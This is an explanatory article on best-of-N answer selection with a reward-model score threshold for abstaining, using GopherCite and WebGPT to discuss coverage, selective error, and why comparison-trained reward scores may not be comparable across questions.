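# Best-of-N Selection with a Reward Model and an "I Don't Know" Fallback

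## How best-of-N selection with an "I don't know" fallback works

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The language model writes several answers to one question, a second model scores each answer, and the system shows the user the one with the highest score. With the "I don't know" fallback, the system returns "I don't know" instead if even the highest score falls below a set level.

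The fallback exists because language models write fluent, plausible answers to questions they cannot answer correctly. But it also withholds some answers that would have been right, and withholding alone does not make the remaining answers more reliable, as it would not if a system skipped half the questions at random. Abstaining helps only when low-scoring answers are more likely to be wrong, so the method depends mostly on the quality of the reward model's scores.

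### From question to output

The procedure uses a language model to write answers and a *reward model* to score them. It has two settings, the number of answers, N, and the score threshold, τ (tau). It runs in four steps.

1. The system puts the question to the language model N times and collects N *candidates*.
2. The reward model takes in the question together with each candidate and returns a number. Higher means better.
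3. The system keeps the candidate with the highest number.
4. If that number is at least τ, the user sees the candidate. If it is lower, the user sees "I don't know", an outcome that researchers call *abstention*.

For a question x with candidate answers y₁, …, y_N, the reward model gives each candidate y a score r(x, y). The candidate with the highest score is y*. The output is y* if r(x, y*) is at least the threshold τ, and "I don't know" otherwise.

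The system selects the highest-scoring candidate, so it abstains exactly when all N candidates score below τ. Drawing more candidates at the same τ can therefore turn an abstention into an answer, but not the reverse. The additional answers aren't necessarily good. A larger N also requires more compute. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the tradeoff as higher expected reward in return for more generation, with diminishing returns as N grows.

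### Why one question gets several answers

A language model can give different replies to the same question because it writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token is chosen partly by chance. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Later tokens build on earlier ones, so two runs that differ at an early token can produce different replies. For example, if one run writes "1887" where another writes "1889", the first will go on to explain 1887.

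A setting called *temperature* controls how much the draws vary. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A token that is twice as likely as another at temperature 1 becomes four times as likely at 0.5 and only about 1.4 times as likely at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token is drawn every time and the N candidates become identical, so the reward model cannot improve the result by choosing among them. Best-of-N therefore needs a temperature above zero, but not so high that the candidates become incoherent. For *WebGPT*, an OpenAI system that browsed the web and then wrote an answer with references, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) chose 0.8 after testing values with human judges.

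### What a reward model learns from

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Its training data most often come from comparisons. For WebGPT, people saw two answers to the same question, each with its references, and marked which was better. Nakano and colleagues trained the final reward models on about 16,000 such comparisons. The training aimed to make the gap between two answers' scores predict how often people prefer the higher-scoring one. Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point gap predicts a preference for the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

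Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that comparison labels show which of two answers is better, but not whether either is acceptable. This hardly matters for plain best-of-N, which needs only a ranking to pick a winner. It matters more when a threshold is added, because the fallback then depends on the score showing whether an answer is good enough to present.

Some developers instead train the scoring model on correctness, especially in mathematics and programming, where a known solution or a test can show whether an answer is right. Such a model is called a *verifier*. It can replace the reward model without changing the four steps.

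### Two questions worked through

Take an invented example with N = 4. The question is "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open?"

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| It opened in 1889, for the World's Fair in Paris. | 1.8 |
| 1889. | 1.1 |
| It opened in 1887. | 0.3 |
| It opened for the World's Fair of 1900. | −0.9 |

With τ at 1.0, the top candidate clears the threshold and the user gets a correct answer. If τ is raised to 2.0, the same candidate falls short and the system makes a *false abstention*, answering "I don't know" even though two of the four candidates had the year right.

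A harder question is how many steps lead up the tower of a certain small village church. The answer is 74, but the language model's training data didn't include this fact.

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| The tower has 112 steps, and visitors can climb it in summer. | 0.7 |
| There are 96 steps. | 0.2 |
| About 120. | −0.4 |
| The church has no tower. | −1.3 |

All four answers are wrong. Plain best-of-N can't detect this, so it shows the highest-scoring one, 112 steps, which is quite possibly also the most persuasive. A threshold of 1.0 would block this answer, but a threshold of 0.5 would let it through. That would be a *false acceptance*, a bad answer that reaches the user because its score was high enough.

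A threshold of 1.0 handles both questions correctly with these scores. If the reward model had given the invented staircase a score of 1.9, no threshold would have blocked it and still released the correct year for the Eiffel Tower.

### Coverage and error

Two questions cannot show how reliable a system is. For that, developers run it on many questions with known answers and count. Here are ten, sorted by the score of the winning candidate:

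| Winner's score | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |

If the system answers everything, it gets four of ten wrong. This is the *base error*, 40%. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and *selective error* is the share of wrong answers among those. At τ = 1.0 the system answers five questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective error 20%. Other thresholds give other pairs:

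| Threshold τ | Coverage | Selective error | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 29% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 20% | 2 |
| 1.4 | 40% | 25% | 3 |
| 1.6 | 30% | 0% | 3 |

Moving τ from 1.0 to 1.4 makes the system answer less often and makes its answers *less* reliable. The only question it drops on the way is the one with score 1.2, which it had right. In general, raising the threshold lowers selective error only if the answers it newly withholds are wrong more often than the answers the system was already showing. (The leap to 0% at τ = 1.6 rests on three answers, and nobody should trust it.)

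Base error is the average of the error rates among shown and withheld answers, weighted by coverage. At τ = 1.0, one of the five shown answers and three of the five withheld answers are wrong, so the base error is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%. For a fixed set of winners, changing the threshold affects only how many of the wrong answers the user sees, not the total number.

How well the fallback separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the scorer. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes two extremes for a system that gets 40% of all questions right. With perfect confidence estimates, the half of the questions it is most confident about would include every one it gets right, so 80% of its answers to that half would be right. With meaningless estimates, 40% of its answers would be right however few questions it answered. In the terms used here, base error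 is 60% in both cases, but selective error at half coverage is 20% with perfect estimates and 60% with meaningless ones.

Real scorers fall in between, and a better one can raise coverage and lower selective error at the same time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) took one answer per question from the language model Qwen3-14B and changed only the scorer that decided which answers to release. The baseline was the model's own estimate that its answer was true, converted to a probability. The replacement was a scorer trained on 8,000 answers labeled for correctness. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, average coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9% and selective error fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the new scorer still beat the baseline, but under a scoring rule that penalized mistakes, a system that never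 answered would have scored higher than either.

Neither coverage nor selective error means much without the other. For example, a system that never answers makes no mistakes, but its coverage is zero and its selective error is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero answers.

### Three ways to go wrong

Selective error counts bad answers without showing where they came from. The procedure can fail at three points.

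*The pool contains no good candidate.* No scorer can select an answer that the language model did not write. Ferrucci and colleagues faced this problem with Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, whose search stage aimed to put the correct answer among its top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions. They write that the system had "no hope" on the rest. More samples help if the language model is sometimes right. If each candidate has a 20% chance of being good, four independent candidates are all bad 41% of the time, and sixteen only 3% of the time. For the church tower question, where the chance is close to zero, more samples mostly produce more invented answers, and abstention is the best output.

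*A good candidate ranks below a bad one.* The language model has produced a good candidate, but the reward model picks the wrong winner. No value of τ can fix this, because the threshold applies only to the winner. A larger N doesn't reliably fix it either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that more samples raise the chance of drawing a strong response but also make it easier to find one that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Rho and Lee measured the net effect in a small synthetic test on 1,000 movie-review prompts, with a sentiment classifier standing in for human judgement. Going from one candidate to 32 raised the average true quality of the winners, but it also raised the number of unacceptable texts with a passing score from 104 to 210.

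*The threshold rejects a good answer.* The language model wrote a good answer and the reward model ranked it first, but its score was below the threshold, as in the Eiffel Tower example at τ = 2.0. Of the three failures, this is the only one that cannot happen with plain best-of-N.

What the user sees depends on where the winner's score falls:

| State of the pool | Winner at or above τ | Winner below τ |
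|---|---|---|
| No good candidate | False acceptance | Justified "I don't know" |
| Good candidate present, bad one wins | False acceptance | False abstention |
| Good candidate wins | Correct answer | False abstention |

Every entry in the right-hand column looks the same if you see only the final output. To decide whether to improve the language model, improve the reward model or lower τ, a developer has to label the losing candidates as well as the winners. This takes N times as much labelling, but the remedies differ enough that it is worth doing for a sample.

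### Where the parts came from

The option to decline is much older than language models. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) showed how a machine reading damaged print could make the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. A follow-up, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived a general relation between the error and rejection rates. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew from this work, in which a "predictor" supplies an answer and a "rejector" determines whether to release it.

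Watson combined ranking and rejection for open-ended questions. It generated several hundred candidates per clue, ranked them with a trained model, and tried to buzz in only if its confidence in the top one exceeded a threshold. According to *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014), the threshold was near 50% by default and was adjusted late in the game.

The modern form of the selection step comes from WebGPT, in which a language model wrote up to 64 answers and a reward model picked one. People preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. But WebGPT almost always tried to answer. A year later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced the reward threshold with GopherCite, a system that declined to answer when the reward score was too low.

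## GopherCite, a 2022 system that declined to answer below a reward threshold

GopherCite was a question-answering system that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced in March 2022. It gave each answer with a passage copied word for word from a web page, so that readers could check the answer against it. The system used best-of-N selection, with up to 64 candidates per question, and the "I don't know" fallback. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in DeepMind's announcement, *GopherCite*, called this fallback "a core contribution" of their work.

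The announcement illustrates the purpose of the quotations with a question about how many times Lake Placid hosted the Winter Olympics. On its own, Gopher, the language model inside GopherCite, listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, but it had made up 1936. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gives the correct years.

### From a search to a quoted answer

Gopher has 280 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Menick and colleagues' system sent each question, unchanged, to Google Search and fetched the text of up to ten result pages. Gopher then wrote each candidate from a single page, going through the pages in order and starting over after the last one. A larger N therefore meant more attempts at each page, and the reward model's choice determined both the wording and the source.

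Each candidate consisted of a claim, a page title and a quotation. While Gopher generated the quotation, the software blocked every token that would not continue some passage of the page, so the quotation was always verbatim, though it could still be irrelevant.

To teach Gopher this format, Menick and colleagues showed it a few examples, had it write tens of thousands of quoted answers, and paid people to mark the good ones. They then fine-tuned Gopher on 5,151 of the approved answers, stopping after only 60 training steps to preserve the variety in its output. They trained the resulting *supervised model* further by reinforcement learning to produce a second version. In this process, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Either version could supply the candidates.

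### What the reward model learned from

Raters judged whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether it was *supported*, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer can meet one criterion without the other. When asked which building in Rennes is the most famous, GopherCite answered Rennes Cathedral and quoted a passage describing it as a Catholic church and a historic monument. Raters found this plausible but unsupported, since the passage doesn't mention fame. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it answered that they are the only fruit that does. The quotation supported this answer, but the answer doesn't explain why, and raters marked it implausible.

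After these two judgements, the raters picked the better of two answers. The reward model, a 7-billion-parameter relative of Gopher, was trained on 33,242 pairs to predict their choice. Menick and colleagues generated and labelled 5,817 of these pairs automatically from FEVER, a collection of claims that annotators had checked against Wikipedia. For some, they turned a claim into a yes-or-no question and paired the answers "yes" and "no" with the same quotation. For others, they kept the answer fixed and paired the real quotation with a fake one made of random sentences. When the researchers rated 50 of the generated pairs themselves, they agreed with the automatic label 87% of the time.

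Menick and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict whether each answer was both supported and plausible, and the training loss averaged this task with the comparison task. The prediction task matters for abstention because it provides a judgement of whether an answer is acceptable in itself, which comparisons do not. However, the threshold was set on the reward, so this task could affect the decision to abstain only indirectly, by shaping the network that computed the reward. Using one threshold for all questions is therefore theoretically doubtful, since comparison training only relates scores for the same question.

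The reward model received the question, the claim and the quotation, but not the page the quotation came from. Menick and colleagues chose this deliberately to match what human raters were shown. As a result, neither the model nor the raters could detect a quotation taken out of context. The score would be the same even if the sentence just before the quotation on the page read "Here is a common myth".

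### What choosing among more candidates gained

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on two sets of questions. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google, most of which have short factual answers. ELI5 contains requests for simple explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". After filtering, 115 questions from the first set and 121 from the second had ratings for every system. The ELI5 filter kept only questions whose top Reddit answer cited a link, which probably made them easier to answer with a quotation than typical questions on the forum.

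The table shows the share of answers that a majority of raters found both supported and plausible, with 90% intervals.

| Source of the answer | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one sample | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
| Reinforcement-learning model, one sample | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0% ± 6.1 | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement-learning model, best of N | 74.8% ± 6.7 (N = 64) | 66.9% ± 7.0 (N = 16) |
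| Human answers from the dataset | 83.5% ± 5.7 | none |

On Natural Questions, selection raised the supervised model's good answers from 58 to 92 without changing the model. On ELI5, it raised the reinforcement-learning model's good answers from 56 to 81. Both gains are far larger than the intervals. Reinforcement learning without selection added 12 good answers on each set.

The best scores are less certain. Menick and colleagues tried several values of N and reported the one that was rated best on each set of test questions, 64 for one and 16 for the other. The best of several noisy results tends to be partly lucky, and a later measurement is consistent with this. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had people rate GopherCite again for comparison with Sparrow, DeepMind's next system of this kind. With the same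 121 ELI5 questions, N and rating procedure, GopherCite scored 59% ± 7.4, down from 67%, or about ten fewer good answers. The two intervals overlap, so chance could account for the drop, but the original 67% is probably somewhat too high.

The Natural Questions result has a different weakness, which is that the same raters supplied the human labels for training and judged the answers. Menick and colleagues had chosen them because they agreed with the researchers' own judgements at least 85% of the time. The 80% therefore partly measures how well the reward model had learned these raters' preferences. For ELI5, the researchers brought in new raters.

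### Why the supervised model won on Natural Questions

On Natural Questions, the reinforcement-learning model scored ten points higher than the supervised model with one sample per question, but five points lower with 64. The five-point gap is six questions out of 115 and could easily be due to chance, but Menick and colleagues offered two explanations for it.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves less to choose from. In a made-up example, model A has a 50% chance of a good answer on every question, while model B always succeeds on 60% of the questions and always fails on the rest. With one sample per question, B does better, at 60% to A's 50%. With sixteen samples and a perfect scorer, A has a good candidate for practically every question, while B is still at 60%. Real models are less extreme, but training that rewards a model for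 its typical answer can push it from A toward B.

The other explanation is the training mix. During reinforcement learning, Gopher was trained on four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions, so it adapted mainly to long explanations. The ELI5 results support this explanation, because the reinforcement-learning model stayed ahead of the supervised one at every N on that set. A loss of variety alone should have hurt it on both sets. Menick and colleagues did not repeat the training with a different mix, which would have separated the two causes.

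Other studies support the first explanation. Nakano and colleagues had already found with WebGPT that reinforcement learning improved single answers but added little when a reward model chose among many, and they also suspected reduced variety. More recent work measures the effect in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, which is what best-of-N would achieve with a perfect scorer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows as reinforcement learning continues. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), three established training methods raised the success rate for a single attempt on two mathematics benchmarks but fell below the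 untrained base model at high k. A fourth method, which the paper recommends, matched or beat the base model even at 256 attempts, so the loss can be avoided.

The effect of reinforcement learning also varies with the task. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) found that it lowered the best result among 128 samples on one set of programming problems, even with extra training. On another set, the highest best-of-128 result came from a model trained with reinforcement learning. A developer who plans to sample many candidates should therefore compare generators at the N the system will use. Comparing them at N = 1 would have led to the wrong choice for Natural Questions, if the six-question difference is real.

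### What answering 70% of the questions bought

Menick and colleagues had GopherCite decline to answer when the winning candidate's reward score fell below a single global threshold. This worked better than a threshold on likelihood, the probability that a language model assigns to an answer's text, whether the likelihood came from the supervised model or the reinforcement-learning model. When the system answered 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions were supported and plausible, compared with about 80% when it answered every question. On ELI5, the share was more than 80%, compared with about 67%.

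The percentages don't show how many good answers the system gave up. The rough counts below assume the figures are exactly 90% and 80% and apply them to the best system in each column of the earlier table.

| | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 80 | 85 |
| Good answers shown | 72 | 68 |
| Bad answers shown | 8 | 17 |
| Questions declined | 35 | 36 |
| Good answers withheld | 20 | 13 |
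| Bad answers withheld | 15 | 23 |

On Natural Questions, GopherCite declined to answer 35 times, and 20 of the answers it withheld were good. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer. On ELI5, where the system made more mistakes to begin with, most of the withheld answers were bad.

With the same number of abstentions, a reward model that scored every good answer above every bad one would have left 80 good answers out of 80 on Natural Questions and 81 out of 85 (95%) on ELI5. Abstaining at random would have left accuracy at 80% and 67%, respectively. GopherCite's reward model performed about halfway between random and perfect on both sets. By these counts, about a third of the bad answers on Natural Questions and more than two fifths of those on ELI5 still got through, although DeepMind's announcement said the system would tell users when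 it could not form a well-supported answer.

Eighty answers are a small sample for estimating an error rate. Menick and colleagues calculated the margins of their other intervals as 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of good answers and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.9 and n = 80, this gives a margin of 5.5 percentage points, so the true share could be from about 84% to 96%. The formula is unreliable for shares close to 100%, and a standard correction, the Wilson interval, gives 83% to 94%. Selective error could therefore be between 6% and 17%, and rating one answer differently would change the estimate by more than a percentage point. For ELI5, where 68 of 85 answers were good, the first formula gives 80% ± 7 percentage points.

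There is much less doubt that the score helped separate good answers from bad ones. In the Natural Questions counts, 43% of the withheld answers were bad, compared with 10% of those shown. If the score were unrelated to answer quality, a gap this wide would occur less than one time in a thousand. The ELI5 gap would be about as unlikely. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the reward score helps decide when to abstain, but it only weakly supports any particular error rate.

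#### Where the threshold came from

Menick and colleagues drew their curves by sliding the threshold across the test questions themselves. They reported no value for τ and no *calibration set*, meaning labelled questions kept apart for choosing it. This flaw is smaller than it may seem, because finding the threshold at which the system answers 70% of a set of questions requires only their scores, not their labels. Bias enters if someone uses the labelled curve to find where it crosses 90% and reports that point. Still, a user of such a system needs a threshold fixed in advance, which the experiment did not test. On new questions, the same τ would give somewhat different coverage and a different error rate, possibly a much higher one if the questions were harder.

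#### The comparison with humans

On Natural Questions, 90% of GopherCite's answers were good, compared with 83.5% for the human baseline, but GopherCite answered only 80 of the 115 questions, while the human baseline covered all of them. When GopherCite answered every question, it gave 92 good answers and the humans gave 96. The humans gave 19 bad answers, so a person who could spot those could also have skipped 35 questions and had only good answers to the remaining 80. How well people would do this is unknown, and Menick and colleagues left the comparison to later work.

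The baseline was also built from annotations made for another purpose. It paired short answers from the dataset's annotators with the Wikipedia passages they had marked, and the raters judged these pairs by GopherCite's criteria.

### Supported and still false

So far, an answer has counted as good if its quotation convinced the raters. Menick and colleagues also checked how often such answers were true. They used TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a superstition, misconception or piece of fiction. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing literally false about the real world. "I don't know" is therefore truthful, so Lin and colleagues also score whether each answer is informative, to prevent a system that always says "I don't know" from getting the best score. Their human participant was truthful on 94% of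 the questions, and both truthful and informative on 87%.

GopherCite, with the supervised model and N = 16, gave supported and plausible answers to 59.3% of these questions, but only 22.2% of its answers were truthful and informative. Gopher without search or quotations scored 21.2%, so adding them made almost no difference to this rate.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". Raters marked this answer plausible and supported, although it is false. GopherCite also answered that firemen burn down houses that contain controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451* as evidence.

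A higher threshold would not fix this. At most 22.4% of the answers were truthful, while 59.3% were supported and plausible, so at least 36.9% were supported and plausible without being truthful. Even if a flawless reward model released every supported and plausible answer and blocked all the others, at least 62% of the released answers (36.9 out of 59.3) would not be truthful, because the raters' labels measured support and plausibility rather than truth.

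Raising τ could even worsen the results on such questions, because a threshold removes the lowest-scoring answers first and those may well be the true ones. Menick and colleagues point out that no web page states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow. A candidate denying that the drink gives you wings would have had nothing to quote and would have looked unsupported, while the answer "wings" came with a perfect quotation. GopherCite did better when a written correction existed. It answered correctly that people use all of their brain, because it found an article debunking the claim that they use only 10%.

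The raters' comments suggest that they knew these claims were untrue. But in the comparison task that produced training labels, they were told to rely only on what the screen showed and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, and those labels had not covered slogans or fiction. Menick and colleagues thought that more attention to such cases in the labelling would help. They also proposed letting the system ask what the user means, for example whether the answer should be literally true or true within a Red Bull advertisement.

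### Abstention by threshold and by imitation

WebGPT, which OpenAI had published three months earlier, handled unanswerable questions differently. Its language model learned by imitating people as they searched the web, and some of those demonstrations avoided answering the question. The model could use a command to end the search and skip the answer if a question was nonsensical or controversial. Any tendency to decline therefore came from the model's training, whereas GopherCite's language model was trained always to answer, and the system abstained in a separate step afterwards.

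The separate step lets operators make GopherCite more or less cautious immediately by changing τ, while changing WebGPT's habits would take new demonstrations and more training. But unlike WebGPT, which could stop early, GopherCite had to write and score all its candidates before it could decline, even for a question that made no sense.

On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were truthful and 54% were both truthful and informative, so about a fifth were truthful but uninformative. Only 0.2% of GopherCite's answers were truthful but uninformative when it was tested without a threshold. Uninformative answers therefore account for some of WebGPT's lead in truthfulness, but its share of answers that were both truthful and informative was still more than twice GopherCite's. The cause is hard to isolate because the two tests used different language models and different raters. Nakano and colleagues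 attributed WebGPT's truthfulness to a preference for reliable sources, which their instructions and the search engine's filtering had encouraged. GopherCite had no such safeguard and passed pages to the language model regardless of where they came from.

Sparrow, GopherCite's successor, kept the reward model but used it to decide whether a reply needed evidence. For each turn of a conversation, it wrote four replies with search results and four without, and showed the highest-scoring of the eight. Its choice of whether to use evidence matched raters' judgement about 90% of the time. Glaese and colleagues also asked raters to mark comparisons in which every reply was poor, and trained the reward model to give all of those replies negative scores. GopherCite's raters could also mark two answers as equally bad, but the comparison training treated this like any other tie, pushing the two scores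 together without lowering them.

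## What a reward-model score means from one question to the next

The method uses the reward model's scores to pick the best candidate and to decide whether to answer "I don't know" instead. Picking the best candidate only requires the scores to rank answers to the same question correctly. Using a single threshold for every "I don't know" decision works only if a score of 1.0 means about the same for a question on the Eiffel Tower as for one on a village church.

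A scorer can be better at telling which prompts have good answers than at telling which answer to a given prompt is best. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, for example, Landesberg (2026) had the language model GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with reference scores for quality. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The correlation between the prompts' average scores works out to about 0.53. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt captured only 21% of what a perfect choice would have gained over a random one.

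Ties caused part of the trouble, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. When Landesberg asked it which of two answers was better, the gain it captured on a set of 7,000 pairs rose from 21% to 61%. But this format would make abstention impossible, because both answers may be bad and a preference between them gives the system no score to compare with a threshold.

### Why comparison training leaves the level of the scores open

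Most reward models learn from comparisons by way of the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that turns the gap between two scores into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. If people preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ for question x, the training loss for that comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the total loss small. Now add a constant c(x) to every score for question x:

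(r(x, y⁺) + c(x)) − (r(x, y⁻) + c(x)) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a question doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) calls the Bradley–Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason. Each question can have its own constant, or *offset*, without affecting how well the model fits the comparisons.

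Take two questions with two candidates each, and a threshold τ of 0.

| | Question A | Question B | Question B with 2 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Other answer | 0.4 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training loss | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Output at τ = 0 | answer | "I don't know" | answer |

Adding 2 to B's scores turns an abstention into an answer and makes B's winner score higher than A's. The training loss is the same with or without this offset, so the right version cannot be determined from any number of comparisons between answers to the same question. In the earlier church tower example, an offset of 1.2 would be enough to make the invented staircase score higher than the correct answer about the Eiffel Tower.

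The usual tests of reward models cannot detect a per-prompt offset either, because benchmarks such as RewardBench check whether a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt correctly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that an offset has no effect on these rankings or on best-of-N selection, but it changes which answers pass a global threshold.

### How much the level varies in trained reward models

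The mathematics allows a reward model to have an arbitrary score offset for each prompt, but real reward models may not have such offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than among answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a public set of answers with human ratings for helpfulness, the share was between 34% and 64% for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. On the older HelpSteer set, it was 45% to 65% for eighteen scoring models and 26% for the human ratings.

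The comparison with people is clearer on HelpSteer2 than on HelpSteer. Only one person rated each HelpSteer answer, and random disagreement among raters makes the human share look smaller than it is. Correcting for this puts the HelpSteer share between 32% and 55%, depending on how reliable one assumes the raters were, which could close much of the gap. On HelpSteer2, the corrected share is still about zero.

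Some of the excess is bias. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter and a longer half. All 17 reward models they checked scored answers to the longer prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings hardly differed. A system that uses the same score threshold for every question would decline long questions more often than the quality of its answers warrants.

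Score levels can also shift between sets of questions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six reward models. The HelpSteer2 answers came from different sources and may have been better, so shifting scores may not explain the whole increase. Still, with one of the models, the share of kept answers that people had rated below 2 out of 4 rose from under 2% to about 8%.

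### Why GopherCite's single threshold worked anyway

The answers GopherCite withheld on Natural Questions were bad about four times as often as those it showed, so the offsets did not make its threshold useless, as they could have in theory. Several features of the system may explain this, though all the explanations below are inferences.

One reason scores may be comparable across questions is that a single network computed them all. It had no separate place to store each question's offset, so it had to compute every score from the text it was given. A feature that makes an answer good for one question, such as a quotation containing the requested date, probably raised scores for other questions too. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) suggests, explicitly as speculation, that reward models may settle on one scale because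 their training data contain many prompts with only a few answers each.

Their experiment does show that the levels are not random. They had five language models answer 4,000 prompts 32 times each, and averaged the rewards for each prompt and model. They then tried to predict these averages with a linear formula that used only a numerical summary of the prompt's text. With one reward model, the formula explained between 46% and 59% of the variation. But a predictable offset need not reflect quality, since a bias against long prompts would also be predictable.

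Modrzejewski and Radzikowski next tested quality more directly. They collected twelve extra answers to each HelpSteer prompt and subtracted the average score of these extras from the score of each original answer. This shifts all the original answers to a prompt equally, so their ranking within each prompt stays the same. Then they kept the top 30% of answers across all prompts. If differences in average score between prompts were only noise, the subtraction should have improved the selection. Instead, the average helpfulness of the kept answers fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In the worst case it fell from 3.27 to 2.94, not far above the 2.83 of a random selection.

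Three of the six reward models were trained only on comparisons, and they lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points. So the levels of their scores contained information about which prompts had good answers, even though the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't require this.

The two invented questions from the start of the report show what goes wrong. The Eiffel Tower winner scored 1.8 and the church tower winner 0.7, a gap of 1.1. Subtracting the average of each pool leaves 1.2 and 0.9, a gap of only 0.3. All four answers about the church were bad, which made their average low, and the subtraction removes exactly that warning. A developer who worries about offsets should therefore not simply center the scores for each question. (The experiment selected individual answers from a large collection, not the winners of best-of-N, so it supports this advice only indirectly.)

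GopherCite's second training task, predicting whether an answer is supported and plausible, may also have moved the reward scores toward a common scale, because that judgement applies in the same way to every question.

An experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski makes this plausible. They trained small reward models on groups of four rated answers. The squared error between scores and ratings splits into two parts. The first depends only on the gaps within a group, and the second is the squared difference between the group's average score and its average rating. The researchers trained some models on both parts and others on the first part alone. With the larger of two network sizes, the models trained on both parts selected answers rated 3.35 on average, against 3.23 for the others. They ranked answers to the same prompt slightly worse, putting 75.3% of pairs in the right order against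 76.1%. When the researchers assigned the groups' average ratings to the wrong prompts, the advantage in selecting answers disappeared.

A less favorable explanation is that GopherCite's test was easy, because Menick and colleagues evaluated the threshold on each set of questions separately. If the reward model systematically scored short factual answers higher than long explanations, that would do no harm within either set, but it would cause problems for a system that used one τ for both kinds of question.

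### Labels that fix the level

Researchers who combine several reward models ran into the offset problem early, because the median or minimum of their scores makes no sense if each model has its own offsets. *Helping or Herding?* adds a small penalty to the loss, proportional to (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the two scores in each comparison toward opposite sides of zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also centers the scores around zero, so that disagreement among its models reflects uncertainty rather than drift.

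This kind of penalty determines the level of the scores, but that level doesn't help the system decide when to abstain. In the example above, a perfectly flexible model would move question A's scores to 0.4 and −0.4 and question B's to 0.25 and −0.25, whether B's answers were both excellent or both terrible. At τ = 0, the system would then answer every question.

The level of a score is meaningful only if the training labels show whether each answer is good in itself. A verifier is trained on answers marked correct or incorrect. Its usual loss for an answer with score s is −log σ(s) if the answer is correct and −log(1 − σ(s)) if it is wrong. Each answer contributes separately to the loss, so an offset added to all of a question's scores no longer cancels. Suppose both answers to question B are wrong. With scores of −0.5 and −1.0, their combined loss is 0.79. Adding 2 to both scores raises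 it to 3.01, so training pushes the scores back down.

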